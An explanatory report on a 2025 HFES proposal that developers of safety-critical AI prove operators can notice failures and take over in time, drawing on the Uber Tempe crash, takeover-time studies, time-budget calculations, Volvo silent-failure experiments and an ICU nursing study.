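# Requiring proof that human operators can detect AI failures and take over in time

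## What the requirement says and the problem it answers

Many AI systems depend for their safety on a human operator who watches the system and takes control when it fails. The operator may be a driver, a pilot, a clinician checking an AI's reading of a scan, a controller in a power plant or someone using a software agent. In 2025 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body of psychologists, engineers and others who study how people work with technology, proposed that developers of safety-critical AI should have to prove that operators can notice failures and take over in time. Its proposal, in *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America’s AI Leadership*, calls for tests with human participants that allow for people who are not fully alert or are busy with something else. This report uses "demonstration" to mean a test of this kind whose results a developer offers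 as evidence that operators can do this.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV carrying Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs and cameras, which let investigators time almost everything that happened.

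Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was traveling at 44 mph. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in such cases while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when this delay began. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, but the system planned only a gentle slowdown because the engineers had ruled out emergency braking when it could soften a collision but not prevent it.

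The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

The same operator had taken over successfully earlier in the trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator had control of the car 3 seconds later. That was an announced failure, one that the system detects and signals. The failure that killed the pedestrian was for practical purposes silent, and the operator, who had to notice it unaided, missed it.

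The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. Contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of adequate defences against automation complacency. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one.

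Uber had trained the operator in a three-week programme that included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test. This operator had since completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber therefore had some evidence of how its operators performed when they were fresh and expected a hazard. Cameras also recorded them on ordinary shifts, which could have provided more useful evidence, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage.

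### Recommendation 7

HFES had been making related arguments for some years. Insurance Journal (2018) reported HFES's view that the Uber crash and fatal Tesla crashes were "symptoms of a serious flaw in the design of autonomy software", and in October 2023 HFES issued a policy statement on guardrails for AI. The 2025 text is a professional society's advice to the US government, and no developer has to follow it.

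In Recommendation 7, HFES asks that developers test safety-critical AI with people and show that operators can "detect AI performance deficiencies and safely assume control" in time to avoid an accident. The requirement has five parts, and a test can satisfy some of them but not others.

1. Representative users. Participants should resemble the people who will use the product. A company's own test drivers are poor stand-ins for the public.
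2. Realistic conditions. HFES wants a wide variety of situations of the sort that users will meet in practice.
3. Detection of the deficiency. A performance deficiency is any case in which the AI does its task wrongly, stops doing it, or meets a situation it cannot handle. Someone who takes control briskly after a buzzer has shown nothing about whether they would have noticed the problem without it.
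4. Safe takeover within the time available. Takeover is the operator's whole resumption of control, from noticing the need to making the situation safe. The Tempe operator did technically take control, since touching the wheel disengaged the system, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.
5. Allowance for low vigilance and competing tasks. Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period. A competing task is any activity that draws the operator's eyes, hands or thought away from supervising.

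The last part most distinguishes the proposal from an ordinary usability trial. HFES wants the time allowed for a safe transition to cover recovering from the inattention that automation causes, as well as deciding and acting. Participants in a usability trial have just read their instructions and are waiting for something to go wrong, so they are about as alert as they will ever be.

HFES would also have developers show that operation with the AI is at least as safe as manual operation, both where the AI is reliable and where it is not. The submission does not specify how to make the comparison when the AI fails. The natural reading is that developers should compare the result with how a person already doing the job by hand would have fared in the same situation. In Tempe, that person would be a driver with her hands on the wheel and the same pedestrian ahead.

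On that reading, the standard requires more than a net benefit. Suppose manual driving on some road produces ten serious crashes a year, and an automated system reduces that to four, three of which are botched takeovers in situations that ordinary drivers would have handled. The system would fail the standard even though it reduces crashes by six a year. Someone who cares only about the total will find this perverse, and they have a point where solid data show a large net gain. But a developer usually lacks such data before release, and HFES observes that little evidence supports the common claim that AI improves safety by removing human error.

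Recommendation 7 applies where a person must take over if the AI fails. HFES proposes certifying systems that run without an operator against the performance of experienced, unimpaired humans. It also asks that any AI capable of harm revert to a safe state when it fails, and that no system require operators to perform beyond human limits, which a demonstration can help identify.

### Supervising and responding

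How much a demonstration must prove depends on the operator's role in the design. For cars, the usual reference is the scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, which runs from Level 0 (warnings and momentary help) to Level 5 (the car drives itself under all conditions). At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, and the driver "must constantly supervise" (SAE International, 2021). At Level 3, the car does all the driving under limited conditions, and the driver must drive "when the feature requests", a signal known as a takeover request.

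The Level 2 driver is therefore responsible for catching failures that the system doesn't flag. The Level 3 driver may stop watching the road but must take over when alerted, which works only if the system detects the problem early enough. Levels describe what a finished feature is meant to do, so they can mislead about what a person must do while the feature is still in development. The NTSB judged that Uber was aiming at Level 4, where the car needs no human backup within its permitted area. Because the system was unfinished, the woman in the driver's seat had to supervise it constantly, as a Level 2 driver would.

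### Why takeover fails

The argument that this duty is too demanding for people is more than forty years old. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mostly about industrial process plants, starts from how designers divide up work. They automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong, and both tasks have inherent problems.

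Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced controller who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a novice when something has gone wrong, which is usually when manual control is needed. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build that picture. An operator who must act immediately has very little information to go on.

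Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. That figure is not a safe allowance, because attention can lapse sooner. The Tempe operator had been supervising for only 19 minutes since she last engaged the system before the crash, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, but she had been glancing at her phone throughout the trip.

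Bainbridge's deeper objection was that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot verify its decisions as they happen. Her remedies included alarms, regular practice and systems that "fail obviously". For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. Anyone designing a demonstration should consider that last possibility, because for some systems an honest demonstration will show that no operator could have coped.

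Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher whose work HFES cites repeatedly, explains the problem in terms of situation awareness, or knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. She argues that people who supervise automation lose this awareness through poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and lack of involvement. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the result the automation conundrum. As a system takes on more functions and becomes more reliable, its operators become less aware of what matters and less likely to be able to take over when they must.

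An operator who checks a system a thousand times and finds nothing wrong reasonably learns that checking is a waste of effort. The NTSB reviewed research on industrial monitoring, air traffic control and other fields, and found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. A good service record is therefore weak evidence that operators can take over safely. Uber's fleet had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. A developer learns a fair amount about the system from trips it handles successfully, but almost nothing about what the operator would have done if it had failed.

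The evidence for the conundrum is uneven. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a count of 26 airline accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand or work with their automation. These accidents show a recurring pattern of failure, but the count leaves out accidents that automation prevented, so it can't establish whether flying became more dangerous. She also grants that drivers using an autopilot may at times be more aware of their surroundings, because they are freer to look around, and at other times much less aware. The conundrum is best treated as a strong tendency whose size varies between systems, which is a reason to measure it in each one.

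Asking operators whether they feel ready is not an adequate substitute for proof that they can take over. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. She also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness and 45% reported growing more complacent.

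### Who answers for a failure

If a system's design predictably makes operators inattentive, it seems unfair to hold them responsible for the consequences. HFES takes this view in Recommendation 4, which would make developers liable for the performance of their systems. It reasons that users often have a limited understanding of what an AI can do, especially in situations it cannot handle, and so cannot make up for its shortcomings.

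A demonstration could easily be used against that principle. Suppose 95 of 100 participants take over in time. This result predicts that roughly one takeover in twenty will fail under those conditions, and the developer knew that when it released the product. After a crash, the developer's lawyers might still argue that nearly everyone takes over in time, so this driver must have been careless. That doesn't follow, because a pass describes how the system performs with a population of users and doesn't set a standard of conduct for any one of them.

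Deliberate rule-breaking is harder to classify, and HFES does not say where foreseeable inattention ends and misconduct begins. Uber forbade operators to use phones at the wheel, under threat of dismissal. The NTSB called one of the operator's long looks away from the road deliberate, but also described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Courts may well divide responsibility differently from Recommendation 4. Uber had good reason to expect phone use, however. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, even though it checked its camera footage infrequently. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, but kept relying on a lone operator's attention as the main safeguard in an emergency. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts the operator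 and reports to a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds.

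## Working out how much time the operator has

Testing whether operators take over in time requires first working out how much time they have. This time budget runs from the first noticeable sign of a failure to the last moment at which action can still prevent harm. In that time, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what is happening, choose a response and reach the controls. The action also needs time to work, so the budget ends before the accident happens. If a tank in a chemical plant is overfilling, for example, the budget ends when closing the valve would no longer prevent an overflow, which may be minutes before the overflow starts.

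### A braking example

The figures in this example are illustrative. A car is travelling at 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second, with an automated system controlling its speed and steering. A stationary vehicle comes into view 200 m ahead, and the system does not register it. If the driver brakes at 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road, the car needs about 78 m to stop. That leaves 122 m in which to start braking, and the car covers this in 4.0 seconds. In general:

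time budget = d/v − v/(2a)

Here d is the distance at which the driver could first notice the problem, v is the speed and a is the deceleration. A driver who brakes half a second after the deadline hits the vehicle at about 49 km/h, because a braking car covers most of its stopping distance while still going fast.

The driver has 4.0 seconds only if they treat the stationary vehicle as a problem on first seeing it. A driver whose car has slowed for traffic hundreds of times has little reason to do so. Suppose the driver expects the system to brake at 100 m and reacts only when it doesn't. The car is then 22 m from the last point at which braking works, and the driver has 0.7 seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which participants who only had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87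 seconds on average. A developer can therefore conclude, without a participant study, that most drivers who wait for the system will crash.

Small changes to the assumptions move the answer a long way:

| Situation | Distance needed to stop | Time budget |
|---|---|---|
| 110 km/h, driver reacts on seeing the vehicle at 200 m | 78 m | 4.0 s |
| Same, but driver waits for a system that normally brakes at 100 m | 78 m | 0.7 s |
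| Same, but driver waits for a system that normally brakes at 187 m | 78 m | 3.6 s |
| 130 km/h, driver reacts at 200 m | 109 m | 2.5 s |
| 110 km/h on a wet road (4 m/s²), driver reacts at 200 m | 117 m | 2.7 s |

The third row describes a system that normally slows the car gently, at 2.5 m/s², and so has to start early. When it fails to slow the car, the driver can notice almost at once. If a system normally brakes late and hard, the driver can't notice the failure until it is nearly too late to respond.

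If the next lane is empty, the driver could also steer around the vehicle, sometimes even when it is too late for braking to prevent a crash, but a developer can't assume the lane will be empty.

The calculation generously assumes full braking from the moment the driver touches the pedal. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) analysed recordings of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems on real roads. In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed) dropped lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Drivers often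 touched the pedal or wheel before the system disengaged, so the lag from their first action was often longer. Drivers in an emergency may brake harder than these drivers did, but the recordings also leave out anyone who never noticed a hazard.

### Why the average driver is the wrong driver

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the takeover request, or from the appearance of the hazard if there is no request, to the driver's first input on the wheel or pedals. An average of 2.5 seconds against a budget of 4.0 seconds can make a design look safer than it is, because most takeovers are fast but some are much slower, and the slow ones cause the crashes.

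A lognormal distribution is a standard curve with this shape. With a mean of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.2, about 10% of drivers take longer than 4 seconds, and 1% take longer than about 6.5. If hesitant braking takes half a second off the time budget, about 17% respond too late. These inputs are illustrative too, but they are close to what experiments find. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), tabulates one experiment in which mean takeover times ran from 2.4 to 3.7 seconds depending on age, traffic and whether the driver was on the phone, with standard deviations between 0.9 and 1.4.

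Even the tail of a fitted curve may miss the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from extreme values beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as when a driver has fallen asleep. An experiment of ordinary size would not record such a case.

### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The researchers analysed the data in three ways. A within-study analysis compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment, so they could attribute a difference in takeover time to the one thing that had changed. A between-study analysis correlated 18 features of the experiments with takeover time across all the studies. This used more of the data but made it easier to confuse one cause with another. A linear mixed-effects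 model, a kind of regression that gives each study its own baseline, combined the two approaches.

The results for takeover requests show why the analysis needed more than one method. Within studies, a request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster. Across all the studies, however, takeovers averaged 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 without one, probably because studies with a request also tended to give drivers more time before a collision, and drivers with more time respond more slowly.

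The within-study comparisons gave these average differences:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Larger time budget instead of a smaller one | +1.35 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound as well as, or instead of, a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |
| Driver could anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| Traffic instead of an empty road* | +0.49 s |
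| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |

\* Five or fewer studies.

Drivers also took over much more slowly when they were holding a device. Age had no consistent effect, which is surprising because older people process information more slowly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously and taking over even when they don't have to.

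The second row of the table is a problem for anyone using these averages to set a time budget. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded times come from people who had just practised. Someone whose car fails for the first time in two years of ownership has had no such practice. The averages are also too low because they omit participants who never responded. Only five of the studies used a real car. Only 34 of the 520 averages come from takeovers without a request, so the collection provides little evidence about silent failures.

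Across 397 conditions, the mean and standard deviation of takeover time had a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to widen the differences between drivers. In the lognormal example, if a competing task or a poor alarm raises the mean from 2.5 to 3.0 seconds and the standard deviation rises in proportion, the share of drivers who take more than 4 seconds roughly doubles, from 10% to almost 20%.

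A later review of 51 studies, by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis in Athens, agrees with some of this. It also found that takeovers take longer when drivers have more time, but only by about 1.8% per extra second, a much smaller effect than Zhang and colleagues found. The two reviews conflict on traffic. Sekadakis and Yannis associate heavier traffic with shorter takeovers, perhaps because it keeps drivers attentive, while Zhang and colleagues found that it lengthened them, perhaps because drivers have more to check. Both could be true in different experiments. The Athens finding most relevant to safety is that shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration and braking, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes after drivers took control, according to NRSO, the road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens.

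### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

Published time budgets usually include all the time until the collision, so they look longer than the budgets calculated above. By that measure, the braking example has a budget of 6.5 seconds instead of 4.0.

Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review that matched the most common time budgets with drivers' takeover times. Drivers given 3 seconds to take over took 1.14 seconds on average, those given 4 took 2.05, those given 6 took 2.69, and those given 7 took 3.04. In another experiment, drivers given a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds.

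Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on ordinary braking, between how quickly drivers can respond and how quickly they see a need to. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat before taking the wheel. A measured takeover time is therefore partly a choice, and it can't safely be applied to a different time budget. Drivers who took 3 seconds when they had 7 might have managed in 2 if they had to, and drivers who took 1.14 seconds when they had 3 might have done so by braking hard without checking behind them. A demonstration has to give participants the same time budget they would have when facing the hazard on the road.

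The test also has to leave room for operators to misjudge how much time they have. A takeover request signals to drivers that they should hurry. In a silent failure, they have to judge the urgency themselves, and someone who wrongly believes the system is still handling the situation may use up the available seconds waiting to see what it does.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low average takeover time shouldn't necessarily be a design target. They would rather engineers gave drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, than designed new kinds of alarm that may save only a fraction of a second.

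### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

The usual definition of takeover time ends at "the start of manual driving", which Liang and colleagues note researchers interpret in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver has taken hold of the controls. Others stop at the first conscious input, which they typically identify as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the second interpretation because getting hands and feet into position is close to a reflex and takes about the same time in most situations, so its timing is little indication of whether the driver understands what is happening.

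Their preferred measure also fails to show that the driver has recovered situation awareness, though to a lesser degree. A driver who jerks the wheel in panic passes the 2-degree threshold as easily as one who has checked the next lane and decided to move into it.

Liang and colleagues therefore divide the budget into the takeover time, which ends at the first conscious input, and a takeover buffer, which is the time left to carry out the manoeuvre with some margin. In the studies they reviewed, the budgets researchers recommended averaged 2.65 seconds for takeover and 6.00 seconds for the buffer. Most of the recommended time therefore comes after the point where takeover research usually stops timing.

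The same team then studied the buffer in a driving simulator for *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). Each of 57 drivers took over nine times at 100 km/h while doing a memory task. Each time, the car sounded a request 7 seconds before it would reach a crash in its lane. Nobody hit anything. Drivers did best, and felt safest, when 5 to 6 seconds remained after they had responded. When they completed their evasive action in less than a second, they tended to rush or overreact. The time they said they wanted was about 6.1 seconds plus 0.86 times their takeover time, or roughly 8.3 seconds for someone who responds in 2.5 seconds.

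These results don't establish how long a buffer should be. Every driver had the same 7 seconds, so those with long buffers were the ones who responded fastest, and they may have been better drivers in other ways. The requests came only 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, so drivers had little time to lose attention. Because every driver avoided the crash, the wish for more time is better evidence about comfort than about safety.

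Liang and colleagues expect drivers to perform better as they get more time to take over, then somewhat worse when that time becomes needlessly long, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They propose that cars predict how long each driver will need and time the request accordingly. This could help with announced failures but not with silent ones, because a system that hasn't detected a problem doesn't issue a request.

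### A number of seconds or a calculation

A regulator can require enough time for the operator to take over by writing a fixed number of seconds into the rule or by making the developer derive a number for each hazard. UN Regulation 157 bases its transition demand on a fixed 10 seconds, and many researchers use 7. An inspector can check a fixed number with a stopwatch, every developer has to meet the same one, and no developer can negotiate a lower one.

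There is little evidence for any particular time budget. The 7-second figure comes from a 2013 simulator experiment that compared only 5 and 7 seconds, and the researchers reported that drivers still had low situation awareness with 7. Recommendations in the studies that Liang and colleagues tabulated range from 5 to 15 seconds. In a later version of the review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) conclude that fixed budgets cannot accommodate the variation between drivers and situations. Zhang and colleagues warn that their meta-analysis is unsuitable for setting a generic safe budget. A fixed budget also cannot be applied to a silent failure, because there is no takeover request from which to measure the time.

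Making developers derive the budget solves both problems but lets them choose the assumptions. The braking example gives 4.0 seconds or 0.7 depending on when the driver starts to suspect the system, and a developer would prefer the first. A regulator could limit this by fixing the inputs developers would be most tempted to skew, such as the road surface and the point at which operators stop trusting the automation, much as aviation rules specify what pilot response time to assume. The regulator could also keep a minimum number of seconds for announced failures. This combination seems better than either approach alone, provided that the developer must then test the derived budget with real operators.

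The developer can also use the derived time budget to decide what to change. If the car in the example travelled at 90 km/h instead of 110, the driver would have 5.9 seconds instead of 4.0. If the spread of takeover times stayed the same, the share of drivers who respond too late would fall from about 10% to under 2%, although some drivers would probably respond more slowly if they had more time.

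## Choosing the AI failures to test

How long operators have to detect a failure and take over depends on the failure. A driver has seconds to react when a car fails to brake for a stationary vehicle, while hospital staff may have months to notice that an algorithm is slowly losing accuracy and still miss it. The tester therefore has to decide which failures participants will face, and a developer who picks easy ones can pass a demonstration without proving much.

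### Kinds of failure

A tester should consider at least five kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Announced failure | A car loses the lane markings and sounds a takeover request | Respond to the signal |
| Silent failure | Cruise control stops slowing for the car ahead and gives no warning | Notice that something expected hasn't happened |
| Confident error | A monitoring tool rates a deteriorating patient "low risk" | Doubt an answer that looks like all the correct ones |
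| Gradual degradation | A scan-reading tool becomes less accurate after a hospital changes its scanners | Spot a trend across many cases |
| Situation outside the design limits | A car approaches debris of a type its sensors can't detect | Know the limit and recognise that this situation exceeds it |

The kinds of failure overlap. "Announced" and "silent" describe whether the system signals the problem, and the other three describe what has gone wrong. A car can announce that it is about to leave its mapped area. A confident error is silent almost by definition, because the system has no indication that its answer is wrong.

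In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) use "silent failure" more narrowly, for a system that isn't working as intended. They use "system limitation" for a car's failure to react to something its manual says it can't detect. The distinction matters for liability and training, but the driver gets no signal in either case, so both count as silent for testing.

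Gradual degradation is the hardest failure to stage, because a test lasts an afternoon and a real decline may take months. *Validation is not enough*, a paper on clinical AI after deployment, notes that confirmed diagnoses often arrive days or weeks later, so hospitals tend to identify failures in retrospect. A tester can compress the decline into one session by giving clinicians a series of cases in which the AI's error rate rises. The tester must not reveal the right answers during the session, since clinicians wouldn't have them that soon at work. A compressed decline is probably easier to notice than a slow one, so a failed test is stronger evidence than a pass.

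### Why takeover requests are not enough

Much of the research on takeover uses failures that the system announces. In the simulator experiment in *Highly automated driving*, for example, the car gave a visual alert and an audio prompt when it met a situation it couldn't manage. Drivers then had 8 seconds to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. The researchers had explained this beforehand, and participants had practised switching the automation on and off.

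That is a reasonable way to test how people respond to an alarm, but the alarm does the detecting. If p is the share of failures that the system announces, A is the share of announced failures that operators handle safely and S is the same share for silent ones, then:

share of all failures handled = pA + (1 − p)S

Suppose operators correctly handle 98% of the failures a system announces and 70% of those it doesn't. If one system announces 99% of its failures, its operators handle about 98% of the total. If another announces only 60%, its operators handle about 87% and mishandle nearly six times as many. A test made up only of takeover requests gives both systems the same score because it measures only how well operators handle announced failures.

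Announced failures still belong in a demonstration, and some are harder to handle than they seem. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* collects accounts from people who use systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. Some describe the car handing back control because it had detected that they weren't paying attention. "I was just not paying attention, and it threw me off," one recalled. The takeover request then reaches a driver who is already distracted, and a test whose participants are waiting for the request won't capture that difficulty.

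### Crashing with eyes on the road

The best evidence on silent failures in cars comes from three test-track experiments at Volvo, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). The 106 participants were Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automation or as test drivers. Each sat at the wheel of an SUV that drove itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes, following a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. The lead car then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, leaving the participant about 3 seconds from hitting it. Participants could also see the obstacle briefly from an earlier curve, 14 seconds before reaching it according to Victor and colleagues and 11 seconds according to a later analysis by Pipkorn and colleagues.

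In the first experiment, the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Researchers had told the 30 participants in general terms to supervise the car, but few supervised it well. Eleven looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Six steered around it, but only one did so before the automatic braking began.

In the other two experiments, the researchers turned the automatic braking off and gave no warning of the obstacle, but they gave participants much more help. In the second experiment, 16 people read a two-page manual on the system's limitations and received reminders when they looked away for too long. In the third, 60 people had half an hour of training, usually some days beforehand, including a video explaining that the car does not detect obstacles in the road. These participants also received reminders, and half of them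 had to keep their hands on the wheel.

| Experiment and obstacle | Hands on wheel required | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Second, garbage bag | No | 5 of 16 |
| Third, inflatable car | No | 3 of 15 |
| Third, garbage bag | No | 4 of 15 |
| Third, inflatable car | Yes | 5 of 15 |
| Third, garbage bag | Yes | 4 of 15 |
| Total | | 21 of 76 (28%) |

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, as intended. Pipkorn and colleagues found from the video that all but one of the 76 drivers watched the road throughout the last 2 seconds. Of the nine who crashed despite being required to hold the wheel, seven had their hands on it 15 seconds before impact. About half of all those who crashed never began to steer, and none of them braked. Noticing the obstacle sooner didn't reduce crashes either. Drivers typically showed surprise about 2 seconds earlier for the inflatable car than for the bag, yet in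 the third experiment eight of 30 crashed in each case.

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it. Of the 16 who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. On a seven-point scale of trust in the car to handle the situation, drivers who crashed averaged 6.2 and the others 3.8. They gave these ratings afterwards, so the outcome may have influenced them, and Pipkorn and colleagues treat the link between trust and crashing only as an association. Trust can't be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle.

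A developer therefore can't offer eye-tracking data or a sensor in the steering wheel as proof that drivers are ready. Gaze over the whole drive may be more informative than gaze at the critical moment. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) linked crashing among 54 of the participants to three habits: looking at the road too little, staring fixedly at the middle of it, and responding slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined these habits separated the people who crashed from the rest very well, but a pattern found in 54 people needs checking on others.

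The 28% figure could be too high or too low for real roads. Participants knew they were in a study, and experimenters sat in the car with them. Some who hit the garbage bag said that hitting it in a controlled test probably wasn't dangerous, which suggests the figure is too high. But few car owners get half an hour of training and then drive under observation, so it could also be too low. The experiments also lacked a group driving by hand, so they can't show how many of the crashes the automation caused. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, made that comparison and found that drivers responded significantly later and came closer to a collision with the automation on.

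Despite these results, holding the wheel can help with some failures. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who ignored reminders had to put their hands back on the wheel, and this improved their response when the car silently drifted out of its lane. Since a safeguard evidently can work for one failure but not another, a demonstration needs to include several kinds of failure.

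### One surprise per person

People are especially bad at handling the first failure of a system that has worked perfectly until then, which researchers call the first-failure effect. This is a problem for testers because participants who have seen one staged failure start looking for the next. This alertness probably partly explains the earlier finding that second takeovers are one second faster than first ones.

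In the second Volvo experiment, experiencing one failure didn't always prepare drivers for another. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 participants did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag. The drift may have been a poor warning, since the car steered itself back within 18 seconds if the driver didn't. Victor and colleagues suggest that trust may also have recovered between the two events. Because a tester can't count on either happening, the cautious assumption is that only a participant's first failure resembles what an unsuspecting owner would face.

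The automation should run without faults for a long time before the staged failure. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, staged one failure per session and found that more people caught it when it came in the first 10 minutes of a half-hour session than in the last 10. This held in two of their three task conditions, and in the other people did equally well early and late. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that after about 20 minutes, people were much worse at detecting failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, unless watching the system was their only task. Glitches in a test rig could therefore keep participants more alert than they would be with the finished product.

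Half an hour without a failure looks like a sensible minimum, and longer would be better. In *Do you trust me?*, an experimenter hidden in the back seat steered a car that participants believed was automated. After a couple of hours on public roads, most of them let it swerve around a sudden hazard without intervening. Hidden drivers are a practical way to stage failures before a product is finished, but a person can't position a car as precisely and repeatably as software can. Many simulator studies require participants to intervene much more often. De Winter, Stanton and colleagues gave participants an event that required intervention about once every 3 minutes, which is too often for anyone to grow complacent in the way that the owner of a reliable car does.

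Testers also have to keep participants from guessing what is coming. Researchers at Volvo told participants they were studying the experience of autonomous driving, then explained the real purpose afterwards and asked them not to tell their colleagues. HFES wants tests to follow informed consent, so participants need to agree in advance that the study may withhold some details, and be told those details at the end. Harmless decoys also help. The Level 2 hazard study included pedestrians who walked toward the road exactly as the dangerous ones did but posed no threat, so participants couldn't assume that every pedestrian was the test.

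Testing several failures this way is expensive. If a developer wants 60 people for each of six failures and each person can be surprised only once, it needs 360 people instead of 60. It can learn more from the same people by staging further failures after the first, as long as it reports those results separately and doesn't count them toward the pass mark.

### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Showing each participant a single surprise failure suits tests of a car that fails once in years of driving. It suits tests of an advisory tool less well, because a nurse or radiologist may see dozens of the tool's outputs in a shift, and some will be wrong. Tests of such a tool should show participants a mix of good and bad advice.

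*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a large test of this kind by researchers at Ohio State University. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. They had either no AI help, an AI-generated percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, a chart of vital signs on which the AI had marked the relevant data, or both kinds of help. They then rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

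Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding marks to the chart alongside the prediction made no significant difference, and marks without a prediction had a similar but weaker effect. Morey and colleagues report that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and don't attribute this to laziness or to participants deliberately leaving the decision to the AI.

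These percentages come from a rating task, so they don't directly measure harm to patients. Nearly all the participants were students, although Morey and colleagues say years of experience don't reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Seeing several bad predictions in a set of ten cases may also have made participants warier than they would be on a ward.

A developer could hide such a result in an average. Suppose nine in ten predictions are of the best kind and improve performance by 60%, while the tenth is of the worst kind and reduces it by 108%. The average is a gain of 43%, which makes the tool look effective. It would still fail the HFES standard, which also covers cases where the AI is unreliable.

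Testing the nurses and the algorithm separately would also have been misleading. The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses found easy without it, and its misleading predictions led them to misjudge those patients. From separate tests, one might have expected the nurses to correct the algorithm. A tester should look for cases that are easy for people and hard for the AI, because they show most clearly what harm the AI can do.

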